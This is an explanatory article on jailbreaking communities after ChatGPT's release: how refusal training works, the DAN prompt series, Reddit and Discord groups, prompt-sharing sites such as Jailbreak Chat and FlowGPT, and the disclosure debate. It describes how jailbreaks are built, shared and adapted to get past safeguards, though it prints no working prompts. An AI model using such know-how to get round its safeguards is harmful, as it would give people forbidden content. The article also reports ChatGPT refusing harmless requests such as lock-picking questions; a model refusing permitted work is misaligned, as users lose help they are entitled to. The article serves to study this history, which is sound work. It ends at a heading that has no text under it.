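# Jailbreaking communities and prompt-sharing websites after ChatGPT's release

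## What did ChatGPT refuse, and what is a jailbreak?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released to the public, free of charge, on 30 November 2022. It answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary language, but it declines some requests. A jailbreak is a prompt (the text a user types), or a series of prompts, that makes a model like ChatGPT give answers its developer trained or set it to refuse. People were writing jailbreaks within hours of the release. Thousands of people later gathered on the discussion site Reddit, the chat platform Discord and websites for collecting prompts. OpenAI, its competitors and the platforms have been working out how to deal with them since.

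ChatGPT refused a wide range of requests, some of them harmless. Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* that when a user asked how to pick a lock, ChatGPT replied, "I cannot provide instructions on how to pick a lock as it is illegal", although in most places people may pick their own locks. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz that the chatbot had even resisted predicting the winner of a college basketball tournament. OpenAI's usage policy gives a better idea of what the company meant to restrict. For their experiments in *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 13 forbidden scenarios from the policy, including hate speech, malware and pornography, but also political lobbying and legal opinions.

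### How a text predictor came to refuse

ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. Developers first train such a model on a huge quantity of text, much of it from the internet. At this stage it has no tendency to protect anyone from harm. Given a question about locks, it continues with whatever text is likely to come next, which may well be a guide to lock-picking, since the internet has many of them. NIST (2025), the US government's standards body, notes that this kind of training gives a model many useful abilities and some harmful ones, and that developers use later training to curb the harmful ones.

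OpenAI (2022) described the later training when it announced ChatGPT. It had three steps:

1. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate the assistant's side.
2. OpenAI took messages the model had written, generated several alternatives to each, and had trainers rank them from best to worst. It used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores an answer roughly as a human ranker would.
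3. The chatbot produced answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot towards the answers with high scores. OpenAI went through this process several times.

Steps 2 and 3 are called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the rankers place a polite refusal above instructions for opening somebody's front door, the chatbot becomes more likely to refuse politely. Refusal training uses this kind of training, with human or AI feedback, to teach a model to decline certain requests.

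Besides training ChatGPT to refuse some requests, OpenAI added a separate content filter that warned about or blocked some types of unsafe text. OpenAI expected the filter to miss some unsafe text and wrongly flag some safe text. A classifier is a separate model that checks prompts or answers and blocks the forbidden ones. "Safeguards" is the general term for everything that makes a deployed model refuse, from training to filters.

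### Why the wording matters

ChatGPT's refusals come from training, which adjusted an enormous number of numerical settings until the words of a refusal became the likely next words after messages resembling the ones in training. No line of code returns a fixed message whenever somebody asks about picking locks, so a programmer can't open a file and read exactly what triggers a refusal. ChatGPT has only a tendency to refuse, and its strength depends on how the message reads.

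Training has an advantage over writing rules, since nobody could write a rule for every bad request and a trained model applies what it has learned to new ones. In an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten soon after the release, Scott Alexander explained that a model "punished" in training for one bigoted sentence becomes less likely to produce a different one. But he doubted that training could ever eliminate bad outputs. He cited an earlier project by the research group Redwood Research, which had tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence. Redwood had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad outputs to halve the rate at which the model produced them, and Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again. If that guess, extrapolated from one small model, is right, cutting failures to about a thousandth of the original rate would take ten halvings, or some 60,000 examples.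 With millions of people using the chatbot, even that rate would leave many failures.

OpenAI listed among ChatGPT's limitations that a small change in phrasing, or just asking the same question again, could change the answer, and said that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". Its example of the phrasing problem was a factual question that the model could answer in one wording but not in another. Refusals are also sensitive to wording, and jailbreaking relies almost entirely on this. A jailbreak keeps the same request but changes the words around it so that the model doesn't refuse.

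In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why refusals are so much more fragile than a model's other abilities. First, developers train a model towards several goals at once, such as continuing text plausibly, following instructions and staying safe, and a prompt can set these against each other. Second, general training covers far more ground than safety training, so a model can handle some kinds of input on which it was never taught to refuse. To test these ideas, they built new attacks based on them and ran the attacks against GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own safety testing and 317 others that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the companies' tests, even though the companies had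 trained against exactly that sort of request.

An answer counted as a success in this experiment if it was on topic, whether or not it was accurate, so the figure measures how often the refusal failed and is a poor guide to how much harm could have followed. Still, the paper's conclusion that jailbreaks are inherent to this way of training, and that larger models alone will not get rid of them, has held up pretty well. Developers have since come to rely more on classifiers. Anthropic found that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, which still leaves a way through for people who keep trying. As late as August 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cited research by one of its two authors that had found tens to hundreds of very broad jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining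 simple, publicly known techniques.

### Narrow jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and software bugs

NIST's glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", which includes failed attempts. In everyday use, the word means a prompt that works. Shen and colleagues give the simplest test, which is whether the model refuses a question asked plainly but answers it when the jailbreak prompt is added.

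How much a jailbreak matters depends largely on how many kinds of request it works for. A narrow one depends on the details of a particular question, so it might produce the lock-picking instructions and do nothing for any other request. A universal jailbreak gets answers to nearly all of a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) makes the same distinction and offers rewards only for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak may still fail on another company's model. NIST calls attacks that carry over from one model to another transferable, and many attacks are not. The prompt behind the lock-picking answer that Metz reported, which came from a website run by a student named Alex Albert, worked on the original ChatGPT but only occasionally on GPT-4.

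Both kinds are failures of a learned tendency rather than software bugs in the ordinary sense. If a missing check lets one customer open another customer's account, an engineer can find and correct the faulty line of code, which closes that particular hole. During a jailbreak, the code runs as its programmers wrote it, so there is no faulty line to correct. The user types into the same box as everybody else, without breaking into a computer or seeing anyone else's data. The developer's patch (a change that stops a known jailbreak from working) usually consists of more training or a better classifier, and a differently worded prompt may get past it.

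People in the field disagree about how much jailbreaks differ from software bugs. Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, which would make jailbreaks much more like bugs. Most companies have handled the two separately. Anthropic sends reports of ordinary software flaws to a separate channel, Google DeepMind and Meta leave jailbreaks out of their vulnerability programmes, and OpenAI left them out of the bounty it opened in April 2023.

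Security engineers have long rated the severity of software flaws on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and said the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. The draft starts from what an attacker gains beyond the tools already available. By that measure the lock-picking answer would score very low, since any library has the same information. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposed a broader scale modelled on the one for software, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

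### iPhones and telephones

The word "jailbreak" comes from mobile phones. Early iPhone owners could install only what Apple allowed, and some removed the restrictions, which they called jailbreaking the phone. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) mentions changing the background image and installing pirated software among the reasons people did this.

Jenna Burrell, director of research at the non-profit institute Data & Society, told Metz that people like Albert were the latest in a long Silicon Valley tradition of breaking new tools. She traced it back at least to the 1950s and the beginnings of phone phreaking, the hacking of telephone systems. The best-known trick was to reproduce certain tones so that the network put a call through for free. Burrell thought much of what she saw in 2023 was "playful hacker behavior", but added that people could use the same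 methods in less playful ways.

Her comparison arguably fits better than the word "jailbreak". Someone who jailbreaks an iPhone makes a lasting change to a device they own. ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls. A jailbreak changes nothing on them, and OpenAI can close the account of anyone who uses one. The phreakers were in much the same position. They were customers of someone else's network who reached it through an ordinary handset and had found out which signals it would respond to.

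ChatGPT lowered the skill required for jailbreaking. Inie and colleagues point out that getting round a phone maker's controls took specialist knowledge, as did attacking earlier kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. With a chatbot, anyone who could write a sentence could try. According to the post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, users had found several ways past the safeguards by the end of the first day. They shared screenshots of their successes on Twitter and Reddit, where anybody could copy them. Inie and colleagues saw the same thing happen within hours whenever a major company released a new model.

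OpenAI had asked for feedback and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits for its services. But it wrote that it was particularly interested in harmful outputs that could come up in "non-adversarial conditions", meaning without anyone trying to cause them. In a jailbreak, the user is trying to cause them.

### Terms from the security world

Computer security already had customs for dealing with outsiders who find flaws, and the argument over jailbreaks has borrowed its vocabulary from them.

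Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others exploit them. The term comes from military war games, in which a red team plays the enemy. NIST reserves it for structured testing, while Inie and colleagues came to apply it to hobbyists on social media as well, many of whom weren't testing for an employer.

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Its rules define which flaws qualify, or are "in scope". Any others are "out of scope" and earn nothing, however serious they are.

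Responsible disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and giving the developer time to fix it before publishing. In cybersecurity the wait is typically a few months, and since 1988 a coordinating centre in the United States has passed reports between researchers and affected companies. Academics who studied jailbreaks tried to follow this practice. Wei and his co-authors sent early results to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both acknowledged them, and left their strongest prompts out of the paper. Shen and colleagues wrote to five organisations, including OpenAI, and one had replied by the time they submitted their study.

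Safe harbour is a promise not to take action against researchers who follow stated rules. It may not cover jailbreakers, because trying to get forbidden answers out of a model breaks the developer's usage policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that a promise covering security research may not protect someone whose findings the security programme excludes. In April 2023 an OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did. The spokesperson added that OpenAI could warn, suspend or ban users who kept submitting prompts that broke its rules.

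## Where did jailbreakers meet, and how did they share prompts?

On the day of ChatGPT's release, people shared jailbreaks as screenshots. A screenshot showed only that a prompt had worked once for one person, and the prompt might stop working for everyone within days. Jailbreakers needed somewhere to store prompts, find out which ones still worked and get help with the ones that didn't. From December 2022 they did this mainly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, where users publicly post, copy and rate prompts. The Taipei Times (2023) reported in April that jailbreakers included large numbers of anonymous Reddit users, as well as tech workers and university professors.

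### Three subreddits

Reddit consists of subreddits, forums on a single subject whose volunteer moderators write the rules. Users submit posts, which others can comment on and vote up or down. Posts that quickly collect upvotes rise to the top of the page, where more people see them. A post can also carry a tag called a flair.

To find out where people were sharing prompts, Shen and colleagues looked for the subreddits with the most activity around ChatGPT and settled on three:

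- r/ChatGPT was the general forum, with 2.3 million accounts, most of whom had come for other things.
- r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, with 97,500 accounts, collected prompts of every kind.
- r/ChatGPTJailbreak was for jailbreaks only. It drew 12,800 members in its first six months, enough to put it in the top 5% of subreddits, and had 13,500 when Shen and colleagues described it. By December 2025, when Reddit banned it, it had over 229,000, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025).

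In the two general subreddits, the flairs "Jailbreak" and "Bypass & Personas" marked posts containing jailbreaks. Each subreddit also had a standard layout for prompts, such as a table, so readers could see where a prompt began and ended and copy all of it. Not all posts shared prompts, even in r/ChatGPTJailbreak, where Shen and colleagues extracted 225 prompts from 1,602 posts. Others contained news, feedback or notices about the community's rules.

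Comments under a shared prompt often reported whether it worked. Users relied on these reports because OpenAI rarely said what it had changed. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, said in December 2022 that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week, but it didn't publish a list of the jailbreaks it had patched. Because ChatGPT's answers varied from one try to the next, several comments reporting the same failure were much better evidence of a change than a single comment.

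Upvotes were a poorer guide to a prompt's reliability, because a post could get many of them just for showing a funny or shocking answer.

### DAN, from December 2022 to October 2023

The best-documented jailbreak of the period is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". According to the Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), its author was a 22-year-old college student who gave only his first name, Walker, to avoid online harassment. He told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that the idea came to him while he was scrolling through r/ChatGPT, where other users were making "evil" versions of the chatbot, and he wanted to make a neutral one. After about an hour and a half of testing, he had a prompt that bypassed the safeguards. He posted it to the same forum in December 2022 under the name walkerspider.

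The post reached the top of r/ChatGPT. Other users tried the prompt, posted excerpts of the results and began to change it. There is some doubt about who came first, because *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, credits the first guide to DAN to a different user, Seabout, who posted it on 15 December. The next day a user called AfSchool posted DAN 2.0 to address some problems in the original, and someone else later posted version 2.5.

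Within days of Walker's post, some people found that his prompt no longer got answers on certain subjects, including covid-19. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was closing the gaps he had found. OpenAI declined to discuss DAN with the Washington Post. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and numbered each new version. DAN 3.0, by a user named David Blunk, came out on 9 January 2023.

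DAN became famous with version 5.0, which a user called SessionGloomy posted on 4 February. SessionGloomy told Getahun that it was a fun task, done partly to see "how popular my post would get in comparison to the other DAN makers posts". A tweet about DAN 5.0 the next day got almost 7,300 likes, and newspapers covered it within two weeks. By 6 February, people on r/ChatGPT were asking whether OpenAI was training the chatbot to stop responding to the word "DAN". According to Vice, users posted DAN 6.0 and a shorter version called SAM, for "Simple DAN", on 7 February. OpenAI seemed to have added more filters by then, and when Vice's reporter tried the method, ChatGPT refused some of the requests.

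In February 2023, Garbage Day, a newsletter about internet culture, noted that users were growing "increasingly paranoid" that OpenAI staff were watching the subreddit and patching jailbreaks as they rose to the top. OpenAI could easily have done this. But even if nobody there read Reddit, a popular prompt might have led to its own patch, because thousands of people were typing nearly the same text into ChatGPT. Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit that records AI failures, told Getahun that users were helping OpenAI build its guardrails "through the examples of our queries". Either way, upvotes probably got a prompt patched sooner as well as bringing it more testers.

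DAN soon spread beyond r/ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues found a version on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023 and variants in other subreddits and on Discord about a month later. Over 276 days, 39 accounts posted the original or a close variant. The researchers found none after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI's patches had made the prompt useless. By then people had long been using other prompts. The most popular successors, which Shen and colleagues group as "Advanced", first appeared in February 2023 and averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the DAN family.

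### Discord servers

Discord is a chat service that began with video game players. Its users gather in servers, groups that newcomers typically join through an invitation link. Each server has separate channels for different topics. People without access can't read members' messages, and search engines don't index them.

Shen and colleagues searched for "ChatGPT" on Disboard, a directory of Discord servers, and checked the 20 results with the most members. Six had channels for collecting prompts, including servers named ChatGPT, BreakGPT and Spreadsheet Warriors. Much as on Reddit, members tagged posts "Jailbreak" or "Bypass" and followed a standard format.

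Reddit and Discord differed mainly in pace. Reddit users post a prompt and wait for votes and comments, whereas people in a busy Discord channel can try it and reply immediately, and the author can post a corrected version a few minutes later. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes Reddit as the place where users reported experimental findings and Discord as the place where they tested together in real time. It also describes the code-hosting site GitHub as a store for techniques that worked and Twitter as the place where the striking ones became famous.

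The researchers also collected their own data from those four platforms between January and May 2025. They logged 198 weaknesses in language models, of which about 85 (42.9%) turned up first on Discord. The exact share doesn't mean much, because the number is small and depends on which servers they could watch. But it shows that Discord was still a place where new material appeared more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

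Discord's other attraction was privacy. Shen and colleagues found that Discord accounts posted more jailbreaks than ordinary prompts (2.6 on average against 2.2), and suggested that its closed nature might be the reason. One group of prompts, which they named "Anarchy", took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. They found Discord comments in which members explicitly asked one another not to post these prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

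Those members gave up the many testers a popular Reddit post would have brought, hoping OpenAI would take longer to notice. It's hard to say whether this worked. The last "Anarchy" prompt the researchers found dates from 9 September 2023, about two and a half weeks after the first one reached Reddit. This is consistent with the members' fear that posting there would draw OpenAI's attention, but it is only one case, and people may also stop sharing a prompt because they have found a better one.

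### The census by Shen and colleagues

The fullest count of this activity is the one in the latest version of Shen and colleagues' paper, from May 2024. They gathered 15,140 prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023, and 1,405 of them, or about 9%, were jailbreaks. Two of the 1,405 came from ready-made collections. The others came from these places:

| Source | Accounts that posted jailbreaks | Jailbreaks | Dates of the prompts |
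|---|---|---|---|
| **Reddit** | | | |
| r/ChatGPT | 147 | 176 | Feb–Nov 2023 |
| r/ChatGPTPromptGenius | 21 | 24 | Dec 2022–Nov 2023 |
| r/ChatGPTJailbreak | 183 | 225 | Feb–Nov 2023 |
| **Discord** | | | |
| ChatGPT | 106 | 214 | Feb–Dec 2023 |
| ChatGPT Prompt Engineering | 37 | 67 | Dec 2022–Dec 2023 |
| Spreadsheet Warriors | 3 | 61 | Dec 2022–Sep 2023 |
| AI Prompt Sharing | 13 | 17 | Mar–Apr 2023 |
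| LLM Promptwriting | 41 | 78 | Mar–Dec 2023 |
| BreakGPT | 10 | 32 | Apr–Sep 2023 |
| **Websites** | | | |
| AIPRM | 23 | 25 | Jan–Jun 2023 |
| FlowGPT | 254 | 405 | Dec 2022–Dec 2023 |
| Jailbreak Chat | not recorded | 79 | Feb–May 2023 |

Over the whole year, the three kinds of platform contributed fairly similar numbers of jailbreaks, with 509 from websites, 469 from Discord and 425 from Reddit.

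The researchers mostly relied on users to identify jailbreaks. They took everything on Jailbreak Chat and r/ChatGPTJailbreak, and elsewhere only the posts that users had tagged or described as jailbreaks. They used software to extract the text that matched each forum's standard layout, and two of them checked the results by hand. Three people also independently sorted 200 of the supposed jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts. Their agreement was 0.925, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the labels were fairly reliable.

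The method is better at avoiding false entries than at finding every jailbreak. It found only 176 among the 163,549 posts on r/ChatGPT in the period, and it would have missed any shared in a screenshot, a comment or an untagged post. It would also have missed Walker's original post, because the r/ChatGPT prompts start in February 2023. The total of 1,405 is best read as the number of jailbreaks, in the places the researchers looked, that people had labelled and laid out for others to copy.

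#### Who posted them

The census covers 7,308 accounts that uploaded prompts, of which 803 uploaded at least one jailbreak. Among those 803 accounts, 632 (79%) shared only one. Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs did most of the jailbreak sharing.

Twenty-eight accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. They made up about 3.5% of the accounts and, by a rough calculation from that average, supplied a little under a fifth of the jailbreaks. Accounts that posted only once supplied nearly half. That isn't especially concentrated for an online community, and it would have been hard to stop the sharing by removing a few leading users. Individual servers could be much more concentrated. Three accounts posted all 61 prompts from Spreadsheet Warriors, and all 61 were jailbreaks.

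The user behind the most productive account in the census shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, from February to October 2023. This person discussed strategy with other members, refined prompts over time and quickly adapted them from the original ChatGPT to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Shen and colleagues also report 131 "jailbreak communities", which are groups of similar prompts, not groups of people. The researchers counted the single-character changes needed to turn one prompt into another, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find the clusters. DAN and its close variants form one cluster. About 91% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts, and these typically involved two accounts and two sources and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. The researchers attribute the difference to people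 copying and modifying prompts that have proved to work, while other prompts disappear soon after somebody posts them.

#### Did posting move from forums to websites?

Through August 2023, between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord. From September, more than 75% came from websites. New jailbreaks had usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites last, 23 days later on average, but two of the newest large clusters of jailbreaks appeared only on one website, FlowGPT. Shen and colleagues think users there had begun to offer a prompt and a model together as a kind of ready-made service, and that the forums were becoming places to advertise it.

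The shift to websites in the census is large, but by autumn 2023 all the website prompts came from FlowGPT. Jailbreak Chat had stopped updating after May, and the last AIPRM prompts date from June. The websites' share would also have risen if Reddit and Discord users were posting less, or had stopped using the tags and layouts the researchers were looking for.

Later evidence suggests that forums remained important to jailbreakers. r/ChatGPTJailbreak's membership grew about seventeenfold between the census and the subreddit's ban, although membership figures include people who only read. *PrompTrend* doesn't allow a comparison with prompt-sharing websites, because Gasmi and colleagues didn't monitor them. In IT Brew's 2026 article *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of the research firm Open Measures said that people discovered jailbreaks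 on the anonymous forum 4chan, developed them together on Discord, sold them on the messaging service Telegram and promoted them on X (formerly Twitter). His account included no prompt-sharing websites, but he studies cybercriminals, and hobbyists may have behaved differently.

### Pliny and BASI PROMPT1NG

The six Discord servers in the census don't include BASI PROMPT1NG, which later became the best known. In 2023 it was either very small or didn't exist yet.

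Its founder goes by Pliny the Prompter or Pliny the Liberator and has kept their real name private, even having their voice disguised on a podcast. The name comes from Pliny the Elder, the Roman admiral and encyclopedist who died after sailing towards Vesuvius as it erupted. The founder told VentureBeat (2024) that the Roman was "an absolute legend". They had never jailbroken anything before language models and were making a living from contract work, some of it red teaming.

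Pliny became known for jailbreaking new models quickly. OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a jailbreak for it on X at 2:29 p.m. Pliny had already bypassed the safeguards of models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. When people reported that one of these jailbreaks had stopped working, Pliny said, it usually took only a few more tries or a small change to get it working again. Pliny knew of none that a developer had fully patched. This is Pliny's own account, but if it is accurate, some of the prompts that Reddit commenters said no longer worked may still have been usable.

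VentureBeat dates the BASI server to May 2023, and other accounts repeat this, but the date is probably too early. In the same interview, in May 2024, Pliny said they had started jailbreaking "about 9 months ago", in late summer 2023. Pliny also recalled that the first members, a handful of friends from Twitter, challenged one another to extract the hidden instructions of custom GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced only in November 2023. Members also made up red-teaming games for each other. Pliny described the server's purpose as teaching people about prompts and jailbreaking, advancing research, and ultimately helping to bring about "Benevolent ASI" (artificial superintelligence), presumably the source of the name BASI.

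Published figures for BASI's size range from over 20,000 to more than 50,000 members, mostly because the server kept growing. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast episode from December 2025, gives 40,000 members and names a second co-founder, John V, who came from prompt engineering and computer vision. The best figures come from Discord, whose public directory listed 53,359 members in May 2026, 5,993 of them online. A few days later, Discord showed 53,423 members and listed the server under "Education". Discord describes its counts as approximate, and they include members who rarely write. BASI was larger than the official server of the French AI company Mistral, which had about 37,000 members.

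Anybody can find the server in the directory and join, in contrast to the secrecy of the members who had asked each other to keep "Anarchy" off public platforms. Because the server is open to everyone, Discord requires its moderators to deal with problems that members report and to know when to pass a case to Discord's own safety staff. Pliny and John V also have a smaller group, BT6, which had 28 members at the end of 2025 and vets newcomers for skill and integrity.

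## How did Jailbreak Chat and other prompt-sharing websites work?

In early 2023 Alex Albert, then a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, built Jailbreak Chat, a website for the many people who only wanted a prompt that still worked. Discord servers suited people who wanted to take part, but their busy channels were little use to someone just looking for a prompt. On Reddit, even popular posts sank down the page within days.

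Albert began in the summer of 2022, when he and his friends tried to get GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to say funny things. After ChatGPT came out, he discovered the jailbreaking subreddits and was soon writing new prompts almost every day. In April 2023, on *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he called the sharing on Reddit "such a disorganized process". People posted prompts at random, some good and some useless, and nobody kept them together. He wanted a single collection for himself and assumed others would too.

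He chose the name because he planned a section for each chatbot. He dropped the sections when he found that the same prompts, with small changes, worked on all the chatbots, though this turned out not to be true of GPT-4.

### Submissions, votes and scores

Albert filled the site with his own prompts and ones he had scraped from Reddit and other forums. Visitors could submit more. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports that new prompts were briefly vetted before they appeared. By April 2023 Albert was adding a prompt only if it had got answers to the worst questions he could think of, such as how to make a weapon. He had adopted this standard only recently, and some of the older prompts could produce little more than a swear word or a tasteless joke.

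Visitors could copy a prompt with one click, or share a link to it instead of pasting a long block of text into a forum. Most of the prompts were templates with a marked space for the user's question, so a visitor could use one without understanding how it worked or even reading it.

Users who logged in could vote a prompt up if it worked and down if it didn't. The site sorted prompts by net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and on 9 June 2023 a prompt named "Dev Mode v2" was at the top. Users could change their votes at any time, so in principle a prompt would fall down the list after OpenAI patched it, but this relied on people coming back to withdraw old upvotes, and probably few did. Piet and colleagues, who later used the votes to test software for detecting jailbreaks, assumed that beginners chose prompts with many net votes and that experienced users chose those gaining votes fastest.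 This assumption fits the way the list worked, since a recent rise in votes is better evidence than a high total that a prompt still works.

In March 2023 Albert added a second measure, the jailbreak score. He wrote roughly 50 questions, ranging from requests for a bad word to very dangerous requests, and combined each one with each jailbreak to prompt GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 then judged whether each answer was offensive, and Albert converted the total into a score from 1 to 100.

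The score didn't depend on a prompt's popularity, but it was crude because any offensive answer counted. A rude reply with no real instructions could count as much as a detailed one. The scores also went out of date almost at once, when OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Albert tried all of the roughly 70 prompts on his site with the new model and reported in *Report #4* of his newsletter that only seven worked well. Most of the others could still get GPT-4 to produce curse words and mildly offensive jokes, but not anything like instructions for a weapon. Even the prompt with the highest score, which had produced the lock-picking answer, was now unreliable. Albert planned to recalculate the scores for GPT-4, but a month later he hadn't done so.

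### A list instead of a thread

Albert thought the site's main benefit was that everyone was now looking at the same prompts. People could see which ones worked and build on them, without needing to "hunt for some post from two months ago". This helped people who wrote jailbreaks, but it probably made more difference to those who didn't. A beginner could copy the first prompt on Jailbreak Chat's list instead of finding a Reddit post, reading the comments to learn whether the prompt still worked, and perhaps asking for help.

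Albert advertised the site on Product Hunt, where people present new products, as "the largest collection of ChatGPT jailbreaks on the internet". It was never very large, and supplied only about a third as many prompts to the census as r/ChatGPTJailbreak. A short list was arguably more useful to beginners, but votes on the site could show only that a prompt had stopped working, whereas Reddit users could post a repaired version in a comment.

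The list was just as convenient for developers. On OpenAI's own forum, a user posted a link to Jailbreak Chat and suggested consulting it for future updates against jailbreaks. Another suggested writing a tool to read the site and turn its prompts into an automatic test, and a third warned that people who used the prompts could lose their accounts. Albert said he knew "for a fact" that OpenAI looked at his site and used some of its ideas for further training. He didn't explain how he knew, but he had been talking to some of the company's employees. OpenAI also had good reason to look at a free, ranked list of its chatbot's failures.

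In a March 2023 VentureBeat interview (*Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch*), Albert said that patches usually didn't come very quickly, and that most jailbreaks stopped working only when OpenAI trained the model further or replaced it. Until then, anyone could copy a working prompt from the list.

### The Prompt Report and Albert's defence of the site

In February 2023 Albert started The Prompt Report, a weekly newsletter about AI news and his jailbreaking. It gained just over 2,500 subscribers in a little under a month. Each issue included tips on writing prompts and a "jailbreak of the week", usually with a link to the site. Readers who recruited friends could earn stickers, hats and T-shirts.

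Much of the growth came from one tweet. On 16 March, two days after GPT-4's release, Albert announced what he described as the first jailbreak to get past its filters every time. The idea came from Vaibhav Kumar, a master's student at Georgia Tech, and Albert had made it work for more kinds of request. The tweet got over 1.4 million views. The newsletter gained 414 subscribers in the week before the tweet, 1,304 in the week after, and 2,195 in the week to 13 April.

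Most of the replies were encouraging, but some people asked why he had published the jailbreak. Albert answered them on 23 March in *Report #5*, under the heading "Why everyone should write jailbreaks". He gave three reasons:

1. A thousand people writing jailbreaks would find many more kinds of attack than ten researchers in a lab, and it was better to find them now than in five years, when models would be more powerful.
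2. Jailbreaks gave a glimpse of the model as it was before OpenAI trained it to behave, and so of the choices the company had made in that training.
3. They were flashy enough to interest people outside the small world of AI enthusiasts. On the podcast he called them "the clickbait of the AI world".

Albert also said he hadn't told OpenAI first because he thought the company already knew about many of these weaknesses, and because Kumar had tried to contact it about his idea weeks before the tweet. He agreed that people should report some flaws confidentially, such as one that exposed users' private data, but he thought a jailbreak was far less serious. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had welcomed this kind of testing in a reply to one of Albert's posts.

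Albert's case for publishing depended on jailbroken answers doing little harm. He said that a dedicated person could find much of the same information online, and that GPT-4's answers tended to lack detail even after a jailbreak. But in the same conversation he said he had been "a little shocked" by how specific the answers from Anthropic's model Claude were. Metz also reported that a user of the site had sent Albert a prompt that could get GPT-4 to give detailed instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. His argument was reasonable for the models of spring 2023, though more so for some than others, and it would clearly get weaker as models improved. Albert more or less accepted this, saying that he would probably need some discretion about what he published in future.

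### FlowGPT and AIPRM

Jailbreak Chat collected only jailbreaks, while most prompt-sharing websites collected prompts of all kinds, including some jailbreaks. AIPRM, a browser extension with a million users, let people insert ready-made prompts into ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues found 3,930 prompts there, fewer than 1% of which were jailbreaks.

FlowGPT had many more prompts than Jailbreak Chat. Its founders described it as a community where anyone could "share and discover the best prompts". Users tagged their own prompts, and "jailbreak" was one of the tags. *FlowGPT Exploring Domains, Output Modalities, and Goals of Community Generated AI Chatbots* dates the site's founding to 7 February 2023, around the time Jailbreak Chat appeared. Shen and colleagues list FlowGPT prompts from as early as December 2022, so one of the dates may be wrong, or users may have moved older prompts there. By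 the end of 2023 they had counted 8,754 prompts on the site. Only 4.6% of these were jailbreaks, but that was still five times the number on Jailbreak Chat.

Many of FlowGPT's "jailbreaks" were different from those on Jailbreak Chat. Piet and colleagues examined a larger set of Shen and colleagues' data, which had 2,674 supposed jailbreaks after they removed duplicates. Using keywords, they identified 1,036 that were long role-play stories for getting explicit content out of a model with weak safeguards, all of them from FlowGPT. A user couldn't attach some other forbidden question to these stories. Only about 900 of the 2,674 were universal jailbreaks.

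This further weakens the evidence that jailbreakers moved from forums to websites in autumn 2023, since a good share of the FlowGPT prompts behind that shift were probably role-play stories like these. If so, much of the apparent move came from the growth of a different hobby whose members used the same tag.

FlowGPT was changing in the same direction. By December 2023 people were sharing whole chatbots there as well as prompts, most often for entertainment, though some helped with work or specialist subjects. Shen and colleagues reported their concerns about jailbreaks to FlowGPT's security team, which began an investigation. The site remained busy, with 4.21 million visits in June 2024. It was apparently still online in 2026, when Urlert's *flowgpt.com*, a short profile from a service that checks web addresses, described it as a marketplace for AI characters and prompts. The profile is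 weak evidence, and it doesn't show how many jailbreaks were left.

### Collections on GitHub

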